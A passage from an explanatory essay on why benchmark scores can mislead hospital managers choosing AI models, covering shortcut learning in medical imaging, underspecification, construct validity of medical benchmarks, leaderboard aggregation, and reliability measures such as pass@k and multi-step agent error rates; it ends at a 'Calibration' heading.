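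DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt models that detect COVID-19 in X-rays. Their positive images came from a public collection of 408 X-rays, many of them cropped from figures in scientific papers, and their negative images came from the NIH. The models did well on new images from these collections but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia in Spain. Simpler networks lost as much. The gap remained when the researchers counted as positive only those Spanish X-rays on which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so a difference in how the disease was defined does not explain it.

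DeGrave and colleagues then edited the images to find out which features mattered. In one pair, they swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell about 280-fold for the positive one. At most four of 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size had as large an effect. This is much stronger evidence than the drop in Valencia, which could have had several causes.

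These models probably harmed few patients. Alex DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

### Shortcuts that work in every hospital

Some shortcuts, such as recognising cows by the grass behind them, also work on data from elsewhere, so testing on that data does not expose them. For example, DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex from X-rays as well at new hospitals as at the original ones. A model could therefore use sex as a clue to COVID-19 wherever more men than women had the disease.

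Some misleading shortcuts are traces of a doctor's judgment. Dermatologists sometimes draw on the skin around a mole they consider suspicious. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, cite a 2019 study by Winkler and colleagues of a skin cancer model that relied heavily on this ink. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* reports that a model rated harmless moles as more dangerous when they had markings nearby, and its specificity dropped significantly. The ink may reflect things the doctor knew that the photograph does not show, so a model may have to use it to get the best possible benchmark score. But a clinic using the model to help decide which moles are suspicious will not have marked them yet.

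Zech and colleagues give a similar example for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors treat it with a chest tube, and the tube is visible in many of the NIH's pneumothorax images. A model that detects tubes could do well on past X-rays from any hospital and still miss untreated patients in an emergency department.

In electronic health records, a doctor's suspicion often appears as an order for a test or a drug. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, September 2026) distinguishes a model's use of these orders from data leakage. The order is already in the record when the model makes its prediction, so the model uses no information from the future. But a warning that depends on the order can only come after a doctor has begun to act.

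Yang, Jiao and colleagues use the Epic sepsis model as their example. An early version had an AUC of 0.62 on predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. The AUC fell to 0.47 when evaluators also excluded predictions made after the first sign that doctors were planning treatment. The updated version hardly depended on such signs. Its AUCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across hospitals, and fell only to 0.80–0.90 when the evaluation stopped at the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

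The drop from 0.62 to 0.47 does not measure exactly how much of the early version's score came from doctors' judgment, because leaving out the later predictions also changes the mix of patients and the share who develop sepsis. Doctors may also have suspected sepsis before they ordered anything. Even so, a hospital that wanted an early warning would have learned much more from the 0.47 than from the overall score. A model that uses doctors' orders can still be useful for other purposes, such as sorting patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis.

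### Equal scores without a rewarded shortcut

In the two-hospital example, the model that used the mark scored higher at A. Suppose instead that the mark and the sign each agreed with the diagnosis in 85% of A's cases. A model that used the sign and a model that used the mark would then tie at A, but at B the first would score 85% and the second 50%. Training could produce either model, and their scores on A's test set would be no basis for choosing between them.

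D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but behave differently elsewhere. When the mark is the better predictor on A's benchmark, a model that avoids it scores 10 points lower, so developers competing on that benchmark have a reason to use it. When the mark and the true sign predict equally well, a model that uses the true sign scores just as high, but it is difficult to make sure that training finds that model.

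The same problem can occur in a model with only two unknown numbers. A standard epidemic model uses β, the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D, the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day. Growth of 10% a day fits both β = 0.3 with D = 5 and β = 0.15 with D = 20. With the first pair, about 6% of the population is infected at the peak, and with the second, about 30%. Early case counts cannot show which forecast is right, however many there are.

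### Three kinds of stress test

A stress test measures how a model behaves on specially chosen or altered cases. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds. A stratified evaluation divides the ordinary test set into groups, such as patients with lighter and darker skin, and compares the model's accuracy across them. A shifted evaluation uses cases that differ from the training data in a known way, such as photographs from a new type of camera. A contrastive evaluation, such as swapping the markers on the COVID-19 X-rays, changes one feature that should not affect the answer and checks whether the answer changes.

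To look for underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same model many times and changed only the random seed, a number that determines arbitrary details such as the model's starting weights. They first trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had already learned from 300 million other images, and varied only the last stage of its training. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations between copies:

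| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% ± 0.2 | 52.0% ± 0.5 |

Copies of ResNet-50 scored almost the same on ordinary images, but their scores varied about 20 times as much on pixelated ones. A copy's score on ordinary images was a poor guide to its score on the altered ones. This is compatible with accuracy on the line, which relates the scores of models that differ widely in quality. The copies differed much less on photographs of objects in unusual settings, so the largest differences come from severe artificial damage to the images.

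The two medical imaging experiments were smaller. For the first, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They tested the copies on images from four types of camera that were in the training data and a fifth that was not. The copies' AUCs varied more on the fifth type, by more than its smaller number of images would explain (p = 0.007). Two copies whose predicted probabilities were about equally reliable on the four familiar types differed clearly in reliability on the fifth.

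For the second experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that names skin conditions and compared their accuracy on different skin types. The copies' accuracy varied more on some skin types than it did overall, so some copies would have looked fairer than others. But this evidence is weak, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory. Chance easily explained the variation in three of the four skin types. The fourth had a p-value of 0.03, and with four tests there is an 11% chance of at least one result that low by luck.

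Underspecification also occurs in models simpler than neural networks. In another experiment, D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predicted eye pressure from genes. All did about equally well on British patients, but their ranking on those patients was only weakly correlated with their ranking on patients from other backgrounds (a correlation of 0.135).

For the manager, this means a retrained model needs new tests even if the developer changed only the random seed and the benchmark score is the same.

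### Medical questions without the pictures

Some newer stress tests examine general models that read text and images together. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, a preprint of work that Nature Medicine published in June 2026, tested six of them on multiple-choice questions that combine a short case description with medical images. Two of the question sets take their names from the medical journals NEJM and JAMA. The researchers removed the images and asked the questions again:

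| Model | NEJM with images | NEJM without | JAMA with images | JAMA without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80.9% | 67.0% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 65.0% | 84.8% | 74.9% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% | 37.3% | 69.9% | 68.9% |

OpenAI o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the same on the JAMA benchmark with images, but without them Gemini's score fell by 9.9 points and o3's by only 2.1. The equal scores did not show that Gemini depended more on the images.

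A text description can be enough to make a diagnosis, so a correct answer without the image is not always suspicious. Gu and colleagues therefore selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed required the image. GPT-5 got 66.3% right with the image and 37.7% without it, compared with 20% for random guessing. GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the image because it usually refused to answer, which a doctor might well prefer.

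The wrong options seem to have helped the models guess. When the researchers replaced all of them with options from unrelated questions, GPT-5's accuracy without images fell to 20%. Its accuracy with images rose to 90.9%, since the unrelated options were easy to rule out. The models may have memorised some published questions, or learned which answer tends to be correct when certain options appear together. Shuffling the options lowered GPT-5's accuracy without images by 5.7 points, a difference of only ten questions.

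In another test, Gu and colleagues replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. This suggests that the model often failed to use the new image properly, although the researchers acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read.

The study's models were old by the time Nature Medicine published it. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* describes another study in the same journal that had already tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Gu and colleagues found that newer models did better under stress, so their figures are a poor guide to how easily current models go wrong. But the models' age does not weaken the finding about the questions. If GPT-5 could answer two thirds of the NEJM set without images, a stronger model probably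 can too, and its score on that set will still not show how well it reads images.

### Training on data from several hospitals

Adding data from hospitals where the shortcut fails can make a model less likely to rely on it. With equal numbers of cases from A and B, the scanner mark agrees with the diagnosis in 72.5% of them and the true sign in 85%, so a model that uses only one feature now does better with the sign. However, a model that can recognise the hospital could get 90% right by using the mark at A and the sign at B, which would leave it with no reliable rule for a third hospital.

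In the experiment that varied pneumonia rates, combining data from two sources did no visible harm when the rates were the same, but encouraged the model to use the hospital as a clue when they differed. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative cases. They also found that better data improved their models far more than a different network design did.

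Careful data collection seems to help prevent shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used special classifiers to check four collections of COVID-19 X-rays for certain shortcuts. It found that image sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early collection by computer scientists, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. One of these, BIMCV, supplied the positive Spanish images in DeGrave and colleagues' study. Their models trained on those images and on negative images from another collection in the same region also did poorly elsewhere. A collection can therefore pass a check for some shortcuts and still contribute to others when combined with different data.

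### Larger pretrained models

Larger models with broader training are, on average, more accurate under stress. BiT scored 55.5% on pixelated images, compared with 19.7% for ResNet-50. But BiT's copies still differed from one another, and they differed more than ResNet-50's copies on images with altered contrast.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, tested 15 large models that accept images for reliance on shortcuts. They started from questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly and kept 124 in which a misleading feature seemed responsible, such as an umbrella that makes a sunny scene look rainy. All 15 models scored below the 40.7% expected from guessing, although they answered 64% to 85% of ordinary questions correctly. The results show that the same shortcuts often mislead different models, but they do not measure how often shortcuts cause errors in normal use,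 because the researchers chose questions that had fooled one strong model.

Additional training on images with misleading features raised one model's accuracy to 78.4% on types of shortcut that the training had not covered. But it also lowered the model's overall performance by about 14%, perhaps because the shortcuts had helped it answer ordinary questions. All the models in this study are from 2025 or earlier.

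### Choosing between models with equal scores

Stress tests detect only the problems somebody thought to test for. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 copies of a language model and found that a copy's result on one stress test was usually a poor predictor of its result on another. A retinal model that works on images from a new camera may therefore still fail on a group of patients that nobody tested it on separately.

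Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, propose training several models at once and forcing each to use different features. In one experiment, three such models gave the same answers to most questions about photographs while relying on different parts of the image. The method makes underspecification visible, and some of the models performed better on shifted data than one trained in the usual way. Someone still has to choose among the models, and their benchmark scores don't help with that. A hospital, for example, could test them on its own labelled cases, or radiologists could check which model relies on real signs of disease.

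## Whether a benchmark measures the ability it is named after

A test's name only describes what its makers hoped to measure. A hospital manager who buys a model because it did well on a test of "clinical reasoning" assumes that the test measures clinical reasoning (Premise 4). The model might also score well because it remembers textbooks or is good at multiple-choice questions, which may be less useful on a ward.

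### Construct validity and its parts

Psychologists have long faced this problem, because nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly. They call such a trait a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the construct it is supposed to measure. It has several parts:

- **Content validity** is the degree to which the questions cover all the important parts of the ability. A pneumonia benchmark that contains only adults' X-rays has low content validity for a hospital that also treats children.
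- **Convergent validity** is agreement with other tests of the same ability. If two tests of X-ray reading rank ten models in unrelated orders, they are probably measuring different things. The counterpart is discriminant validity, which requires weaker agreement with tests of other abilities. A test of X-ray reading that ranked models exactly as a spelling test does would be suspect.
- **Predictive validity** is the degree to which scores forecast performance in real use. A sepsis benchmark has it if the models with higher scores go on to give better warnings on wards.

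In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks to compare how the benchmarks ranked them. A knowledge test and a reasoning test often ranked the models as similarly as two reasoning tests did, so the different names did not reflect a visible difference in what the tests measured. Two benchmarks with the same scoring format, such as multiple choice, also tended to rank models alike. In one analysis, a shared format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did.

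BBQ, a popular benchmark meant to detect social bias, may measure reasoning more than bias. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't say. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons poorly. BBQ's accuracy score ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like other tests of bias.

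Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for the same safety concept often disagreed. This is harder to interpret than a benchmark with the wrong name, because a concept such as bias may have several parts that don't vary together.

### From a score to a claim about ability

Freiesleben and Zezulka treat validity as a property of a claim that somebody bases on a score. They group the assumptions behind such claims into several kinds of validity. For an X-ray model, the claims and the assumptions they add would be:

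| Claim | Added assumptions | Kind of validity |
|---|---|---|
| It will do as well on more X-rays from the same source | The test cases are independent of the model, i.i.d. and numerous | Internal |
| It will do as well on other pneumonia benchmarks | Results hold for other datasets and metrics | External |
| It is this good at detecting pneumonia | The dataset and metric represent the task properly | Content |
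| It will be this useful in the clinic | The metric reflects the costs of errors, and the task matches what the clinic needs | Consequential |

In general, each claim also needs the assumptions in the rows above it.

Freiesleben and Zezulka apply this scheme to ImageNet, where the claim about content has problems. Of its 1,000 classes, 120 are dog breeds, so telling terriers apart counts for far more than it would in most uses. Each photograph has one official label, although about 20% have several plausible ones. To compensate, the competition allowed five guesses per photograph. Given a photograph of a miniature schnauzer, a model that guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" is marked right, while one that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign is marked wrong, even if the dog is sitting on a street.

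Researchers have concluded that a model's error rate on ImageNet does not show how often it would misclassify images in general. They also concluded that ImageNet's ranking of models supports a claim about progress, because the ranking carries over to other image collections.

Even when a benchmark has high content validity, meaning that it represents its task well, a high score may not mean that a model is useful. WeatherBench, a weather forecasting benchmark, has high content validity, and the neural network GraphCast beat a leading physical model on several of its measures. But the benchmark's standard measures penalise missed storms too little, and GraphCast tends to produce blurry long-range forecasts as a hedge against uncertainty. GraphCast also doesn't estimate that uncertainty, and energy companies need such estimates for planning.

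### A review of 445 language-model benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12% took all their questions from whatever data was easy to obtain. Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53% gave evidence of construct validity.

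Bean and colleagues use AIME, a mathematics competition, to show how convenient questions can mislead. AIME bans calculators, so its questions involve numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A language model's score on AIME therefore wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers.

The reviewers judged articles and did not test the benchmarks. When two of them coded the same article, their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The percentages are good evidence that benchmark makers often neglect validity, but a benchmark without evidence of validity may still measure the ability it is named after.

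### Medical licensing exams

MedQA, the best-known medical benchmark for language models, consists of multiple-choice questions in the style of the American licensing exam. OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 96% on it by 2024. Leading models now score higher than most physicians on structured clinical evaluations, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, but nearly half of clinical AI studies rely on simulated scenarios.

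A licensing exam can leave out much of a doctor's job because candidates also go through years of supervised training with patients. Someone who passes has usually learned to take a patient's history and find what matters in a long record. A model with the same score has had no such training, so its score is weaker evidence of the abilities the exam leaves out.

In *Questioning Our Questions*, Kim and Yoon (2025) tested how well medical benchmarks predict performance on clinical tasks. They collected 702 results for 85 models from 168 clinical studies and compared them with the models' benchmark scores. MedQA was the best predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.59, where 1 would mean it always ranked the models in the same order as the clinical studies. It correlated more strongly with other medical benchmarks, at 0.81 on average. MedQA predicted performance on diagnosis and treatment better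 than on communicating with patients or extracting information from text.

The 0.59 figure could be too high as a guide to real work, because 66% of the "clinical" results came from multiple-choice questions. It could also be too low, because the average clinical task compared fewer than four models, and chance can easily change the ranking of so few. Either way, exam scores give some information about clinical performance but leave a lot of it unexplained.

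### Exam questions and hospital records

In an early test in 2024, Hager and colleagues gave language models built on Llama 2 the hospital records of 2,400 real patients, each with one of four common abdominal diseases. The models diagnosed less accurately than doctors, often failed to follow treatment guidelines, and were sensitive to the order in which they received the information.

*BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 newer models on a much wider range of clinical text. Its 87 tasks covered nine languages and came from 59 sources, including hospital notes and online consultations. When the models were given no worked examples, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash did best, with 44.8 out of 100. DeepSeek-R1, which had scored 92 on a licensing exam dataset, got 44.2.

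News of the result spread in a slightly garbled form. Mass General Brigham's *New Benchmark Evaluates AI for Everyday Patient Care* attributes the 92 and the 44.8 to the same model, which makes little difference. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) makes a more serious mistake in concluding that the best model handled fewer than half of the tasks. The 44.8 is an average of several different measures, and the best scores varied enormously between kinds of task:

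| Kind of task | Measure | Best score without examples |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one statement follows from another | Accuracy | 87.6 |
| Sorting texts into categories | Accuracy | 70.9 |
| Finding and labelling medical terms | F1 | 49.4 |
| Summarising | Word overlap | 34.7 |
| Answering health questions | Word overlap | 18.4 |
| Assigning standard medical codes | Accuracy or F1 | 9.9 |

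An exam question is a tidy paragraph written to contain the relevant facts, and it comes with a short list of possible answers. These questions use clinical notes, which are full of abbreviations and irrelevant detail. A model may have to find every drug in a note or pick the right code from thousands, and on many tasks it gets no credit if its answer is in the wrong format.

The scoring also differs, which makes it hard to compare 92 with 44. Word overlap counts the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. If the reference is "The patient should stop taking ibuprofen", the answer "Advise against further ibuprofen use" shares only one word with it and scores poorly. Two good doctors answering the same question would probably also score far below 100 if one's answer were used as the reference for the other's. Without a human baseline, readers cannot tell how far 44.8 is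 from a doctor's score, and Wu and colleagues recommend that future work include one.

Some of the shortfall probably arose because models did not know what kind of answer the scorers wanted. When Wu and colleagues added five random worked examples to each task, 91 of the 95 models improved, and Gemini-1.5-Pro rose from 43.8 to 55.5. Five examples can show a model how to label a drug or how long a summary should be, but they are too few to teach it much medicine.

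### What a BRIDGE score predicts

For a hospital that wants a model to read its records, BRIDGE has better content validity than a licensing exam. Its predictive validity is unknown, because Wu and colleagues did not compare the scores with results in clinics. They warn that the scores are not equivalent to performance in a specific clinical use, and recommend BRIDGE as a starting point for choosing which models to test further.

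A model's overall benchmark score is a poor guide to how well it will do in any single use. *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark from Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital, has a public leaderboard. In April 2026, the top model when tested without examples was Google's Gemma 4 31B, with an average of 46.7. It scored 98 on a set of Russian yes-or-no questions and 0 at assigning tumour codes to Spanish case reports. A hospital that wanted help with medical coding would learn far more from the 0 than from the average. The April leaderboard also does not cover the stronger models that companies have released since.

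### Wrong and disputed labels

A metric compares a model's answers with the official ones, so a correct answer counts as a mistake wherever the official label is wrong. Suppose 5% of the labels on a yes-or-no test are wrong. A flawless model would score 95%, and a model that scored 97% must have reproduced some of the wrong labels.

Wrong labels matter more as models improve. If a model is right about 99% of cases and its errors are unrelated to those in the labels, it will disagree with the label in 5.9% of cases. The label is wrong in about five out of six of these disagreements, so most of the model's apparent errors are mistakes in the labels. Wu and colleagues kept the labels that came with each dataset in BRIDGE and did not have clinicians recheck them.

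Experts sometimes disagree about the right answer, as the radiologists who labelled CheXNet's test images often did. A model that scores well on such labels may have learned the habits of one group of experts. Rechecking the labels would not solve this, but a test could accept more than one answer or report how often experts disagree.

### A difficulty mix unlike that of real work

Even with perfect labels, an average depends on how many questions are easy and how many are hard. Suppose model A answers 97% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones correctly, and model B answers 93% and 60%:

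| Share of hard questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (benchmark) | 91.3% | 89.7% |
| 50% (specialist clinic) | 68.5% | 76.5% |

A wins on the benchmark, but B would be much better in the clinic.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, derive a limit on this effect. They place every question on a scale from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). Let W be the average distance that the benchmark's questions would have to move along the scale to match the mix in the intended use. Let L be the fastest rate at which the gap between two models changes with difficulty. Then

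|gap on the benchmark − gap in the intended use| ≤ L · W

If W is 0.10 and L is 0.5, the gap between two models on the benchmark can differ from their gap in the intended use by at most 5 percentage points. A model that leads by more than that in the intended use must also lead on the benchmark.

Sun and colleagues estimated the difficulty of the questions in 25 popular benchmarks from how well models of varying ability answered them. In ten of the benchmarks, W was at least 0.10. They compared each benchmark with an even spread of difficulty, which they chose as a neutral default, but real work rarely has an even spread. A hospital would need to know the mix of difficulty in its own work to use the formula, and it would need to measure difficulty for models, which may differ from difficulty for doctors.

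### Combining many tests into one ranking

Leaderboards often combine dozens of tests into a single ranking. In 2024, Moritz Hardt and Guanhua Zhang compared this to an election, with the tests as voters and the models as candidates. In an election with three or more candidates, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

This happens with real scores too. Here are three models' results on three tasks from the leaderboard that Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital maintain:

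| Task | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting death in hospital | 87.1 | 70.7 | 32.9 |
| Diagnosing abdominal disease | 93.0 | 92.5 | 95.4 |
| Coding diagnoses in Spanish | 13.0 | 16.4 | 14.8 |

Gemma beats GPT-4o on two of the three tasks, GPT-4o beats Gemini on two, and Gemini beats Gemma on two, so none of the three is clearly the best overall.

Averaging the scores avoids the circle and puts Gemma first, with 64.4, but mainly because scores on the first task are so far apart. That task is also scored by plain accuracy, which gives a misleadingly high score to a program that predicts survival for everyone. On the full leaderboard, this one task out of 87 accounts for about a third of Gemma's 1.9-point lead over Gemini.

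Averaging ranks instead of scores would stop one task from dominating. But the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable conditions, one of which is that the order of two candidates should not depend on a third. Hardt and Zhang found that the more the individual tests in existing benchmarks disagreed, the more easily irrelevant changes altered the overall ranking. A hospital can avoid the problem by choosing the tests closest to its intended use and deciding for itself how much each one matters.

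### The common factors behind benchmark scores

In 2021, *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* argued that no dataset can measure a general ability such as language understanding, partly because benchmark makers choose the component tasks arbitrarily. The best reply is that models tend to rank similarly on very different benchmarks, which would be surprising if the rankings depended only on the choice of tasks.

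Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, provide strong evidence of such agreement. They collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Where they had complete sets of scores, two underlying factors explained more than 90% of the variation between models. In simplified form, each model has two strengths, a₁ and a₂, each benchmark has two weights, c₁ and c₂, and the model's score s on the benchmark follows from

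log(s / (1 − s)) ≈ a₁c₁ + a₂c₂

For example, a model with strengths of 2 and 0.5 would score about 82% on a benchmark with weights of 0.5 and 1, and 50% on one with weights of 0.5 and −2. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some of the scores and predicted them from the rest, the median error was 4.6 percentage points. Using a model's scores on five well-chosen benchmarks, they predicted its other scores with a median error of 3.9 points.

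In Kim and Yoon's medical data, scores on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, had a correlation of 0.54 with the clinical results, almost as high as MedQA's 0.59. Arithmetic problems contain no medicine, so a general factor probably accounts for much of both correlations.

This is good evidence that benchmarks measure something broader than their own questions, but it does not establish that a model is suitable for a particular job. Part of the agreement may reflect progress over time. Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size predicts vocabulary well because both increase with age, but it is little help in predicting which of two ten-year-olds knows more words. Similarly, newer models tend to be better at almost everything, but a hospital usually has to choose between a few recent models of similar overall strength. The differences that matter to the hospital may be in the part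 of the scores that the two factors don't explain.

The factors also come entirely from benchmarks, which share features that many jobs lack, such as clear questions and automatic scoring. Zeng and Papailiopoulos caution that predicting a test's score does not make the test unnecessary, since running it can still show where a model fails.

Finally, published scores can supply a model's strengths, a₁ and a₂, but not the weights, c₁ and c₂, that the formula needs for summarising one hospital's records. To estimate those weights, the hospital would have to test several models on that work.

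## Average accuracy and dependability

Average accuracy alone does not show that a model's errors are rare and mild enough to accept, though a hospital manager who reads that a model is right 95% of the time may assume so (Premise 5). Suppose two models each make 50 mistakes on 1,000 X-rays. One mislabels 49 old scars as pneumonia and misses one collapsed lung. The other mislabels 10 scars as pneumonia and misses 40 collapsed lungs. Both are 95% accurate, but the second is far more dangerous.

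### What engineers mean by dependability

Engineers call a system dependable if it fails rarely and predictably enough that people are justified in relying on it. Reliability, a narrower concept, is the probability that the system works without failure for a given time or number of uses under given conditions.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the right way to state a dependability requirement depends on the system. For software that constantly controls something dangerous, engineers can limit the number of failures per hour. For a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system, they can limit the probability that it fails when needed. For an airline's booking system, they can limit the time it is out of service.

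Dependability also differs from accuracy, robustness and calibration. Robustness, which stress tests measure, is how well performance holds up when conditions change. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A system can be dependable without being highly accurate on every case. For example, a model that interprets only 60% of X-rays and passes the rest to a radiologist could be dependable if it is almost never wrong about the ones it interprets.

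### Two models that are right 90% of the time

Suppose model A always answers the same 90 of 100 questions correctly and always fails the other ten, while model B has a 10% chance of error each time it answers any question. Both have an accuracy of 90%. If a tester picks a question at random and asks it five times, A has a 90% chance of answering correctly all five times, and B has a 59% chance (0.9⁵).

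A is safer if the hospital can recognise the cases it fails. If they all come from portable scanners, for example, staff can send those X-rays to a radiologist. If the hospital can't recognise them, repeating the question won't reveal the errors, because A gets the same patients wrong every time. Repetition makes B's errors easier to catch. The majority of five answers from B will be right 99.1% of the time, compared with 90% for A. If the hospital asks only once per patient and can't recognise the difficult cases, the two models are equally risky.

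*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency by running each task several times. If p is the share of runs that succeed, the task's consistency is (2p − 1)². Model A would score 1 and model B 0.64. A model that failed every task every time would also score 1, so a consistency score is only useful alongside an accuracy score.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

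Developers often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k tries succeeds. The probability that all k succeed is written pass^k. If each try independently succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

If a model has a 90% chance of completing a task on each independent try, the chance that at least one of four tries succeeds (pass@4) is 99.99%, while the chance that all four succeed (pass^4) is 66%. As the number of tries k grows, pass@k approaches 100% and pass^k approaches zero. Pass@k is the right measure if something can pick out the successful try, and pass^k is the right measure if people will act on every answer.

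*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) applied both measures to 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants. The researchers asked each question six times and estimated the results of four tries from those six. For example, a model that gets five of the six right has a single-try score of 83%. Its pass^4 is 33%, because only five of the 15 ways to choose four of its answers avoid the mistake. Its pass@4 is 100%.

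The strictest measure requires four correct answers to all four questions in a group, or 16 in all:

| Model | One try | At least one of 4 tries | All 4 tries | All 16 in a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
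| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five of the 18 models scored 96% to 98% on single tries but averaged 85.8% on the strictest measure. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points when all 16 answers had to be right.

GPT-6.2 Astra resembles model A in that it mostly failed the same questions every time. As a result, it scored 92.4% on the strictest measure. If its errors had been random, its 97.8% chance of success on each try would have given it about 70%. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

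About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, such as miscounting objects. More reasoning hardly helped with these. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high lifted its strictest score from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones.

These scores do not measure how often the models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had gotten wrong. Four people who each answered one question from every group were right 90.8% of the time, below the best models' single-try scores. Nobody asked them the same question repeatedly, so there is no human figure for consistency.

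### Errors over many steps

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps, such as searching records, editing a file and sending a message. If a task has 20 steps and each independently succeeds 95% of the time, the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To complete 90% of such tasks, the agent must complete each step correctly about 99.5% of the time.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent and go uncorrected. If the agent fails every step for the same 5% of patients and no steps for the others, it completes 95% of tasks. If errors are independent but the agent notices and corrects half of them, the success rate rises to 97.5% per step and 60% for the whole task. If it corrects nine in ten, it completes the whole task 90% of the time.

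Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has research tasks involving web pages and files, and τ-bench simulates airline customer service. They ran every task five times, reworded the instructions, and made some of the agents' tools fail. Over that period, accuracy rose, but their overall measure of reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The agents handled tool failures well, but many were sensitive to changes in wording. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

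Companies have since released stronger models than any of these 15, and GPT-6.2 Astra's results on easy questions suggest that consistency can be high. But each of those questions took only one step, so the results don't show whether models have become equally dependable on long tasks. The overall measure gives equal weight to consistency, robustness and the quality of the agents' confidence estimates, and different weights could produce a different trend.

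Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of that average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still get a high score. The review *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) similarly describes agents' failures as mostly harmless but occasionally catastrophic. On τ-bench, the newest models broke fewer rules than older ones. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

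### Calibration

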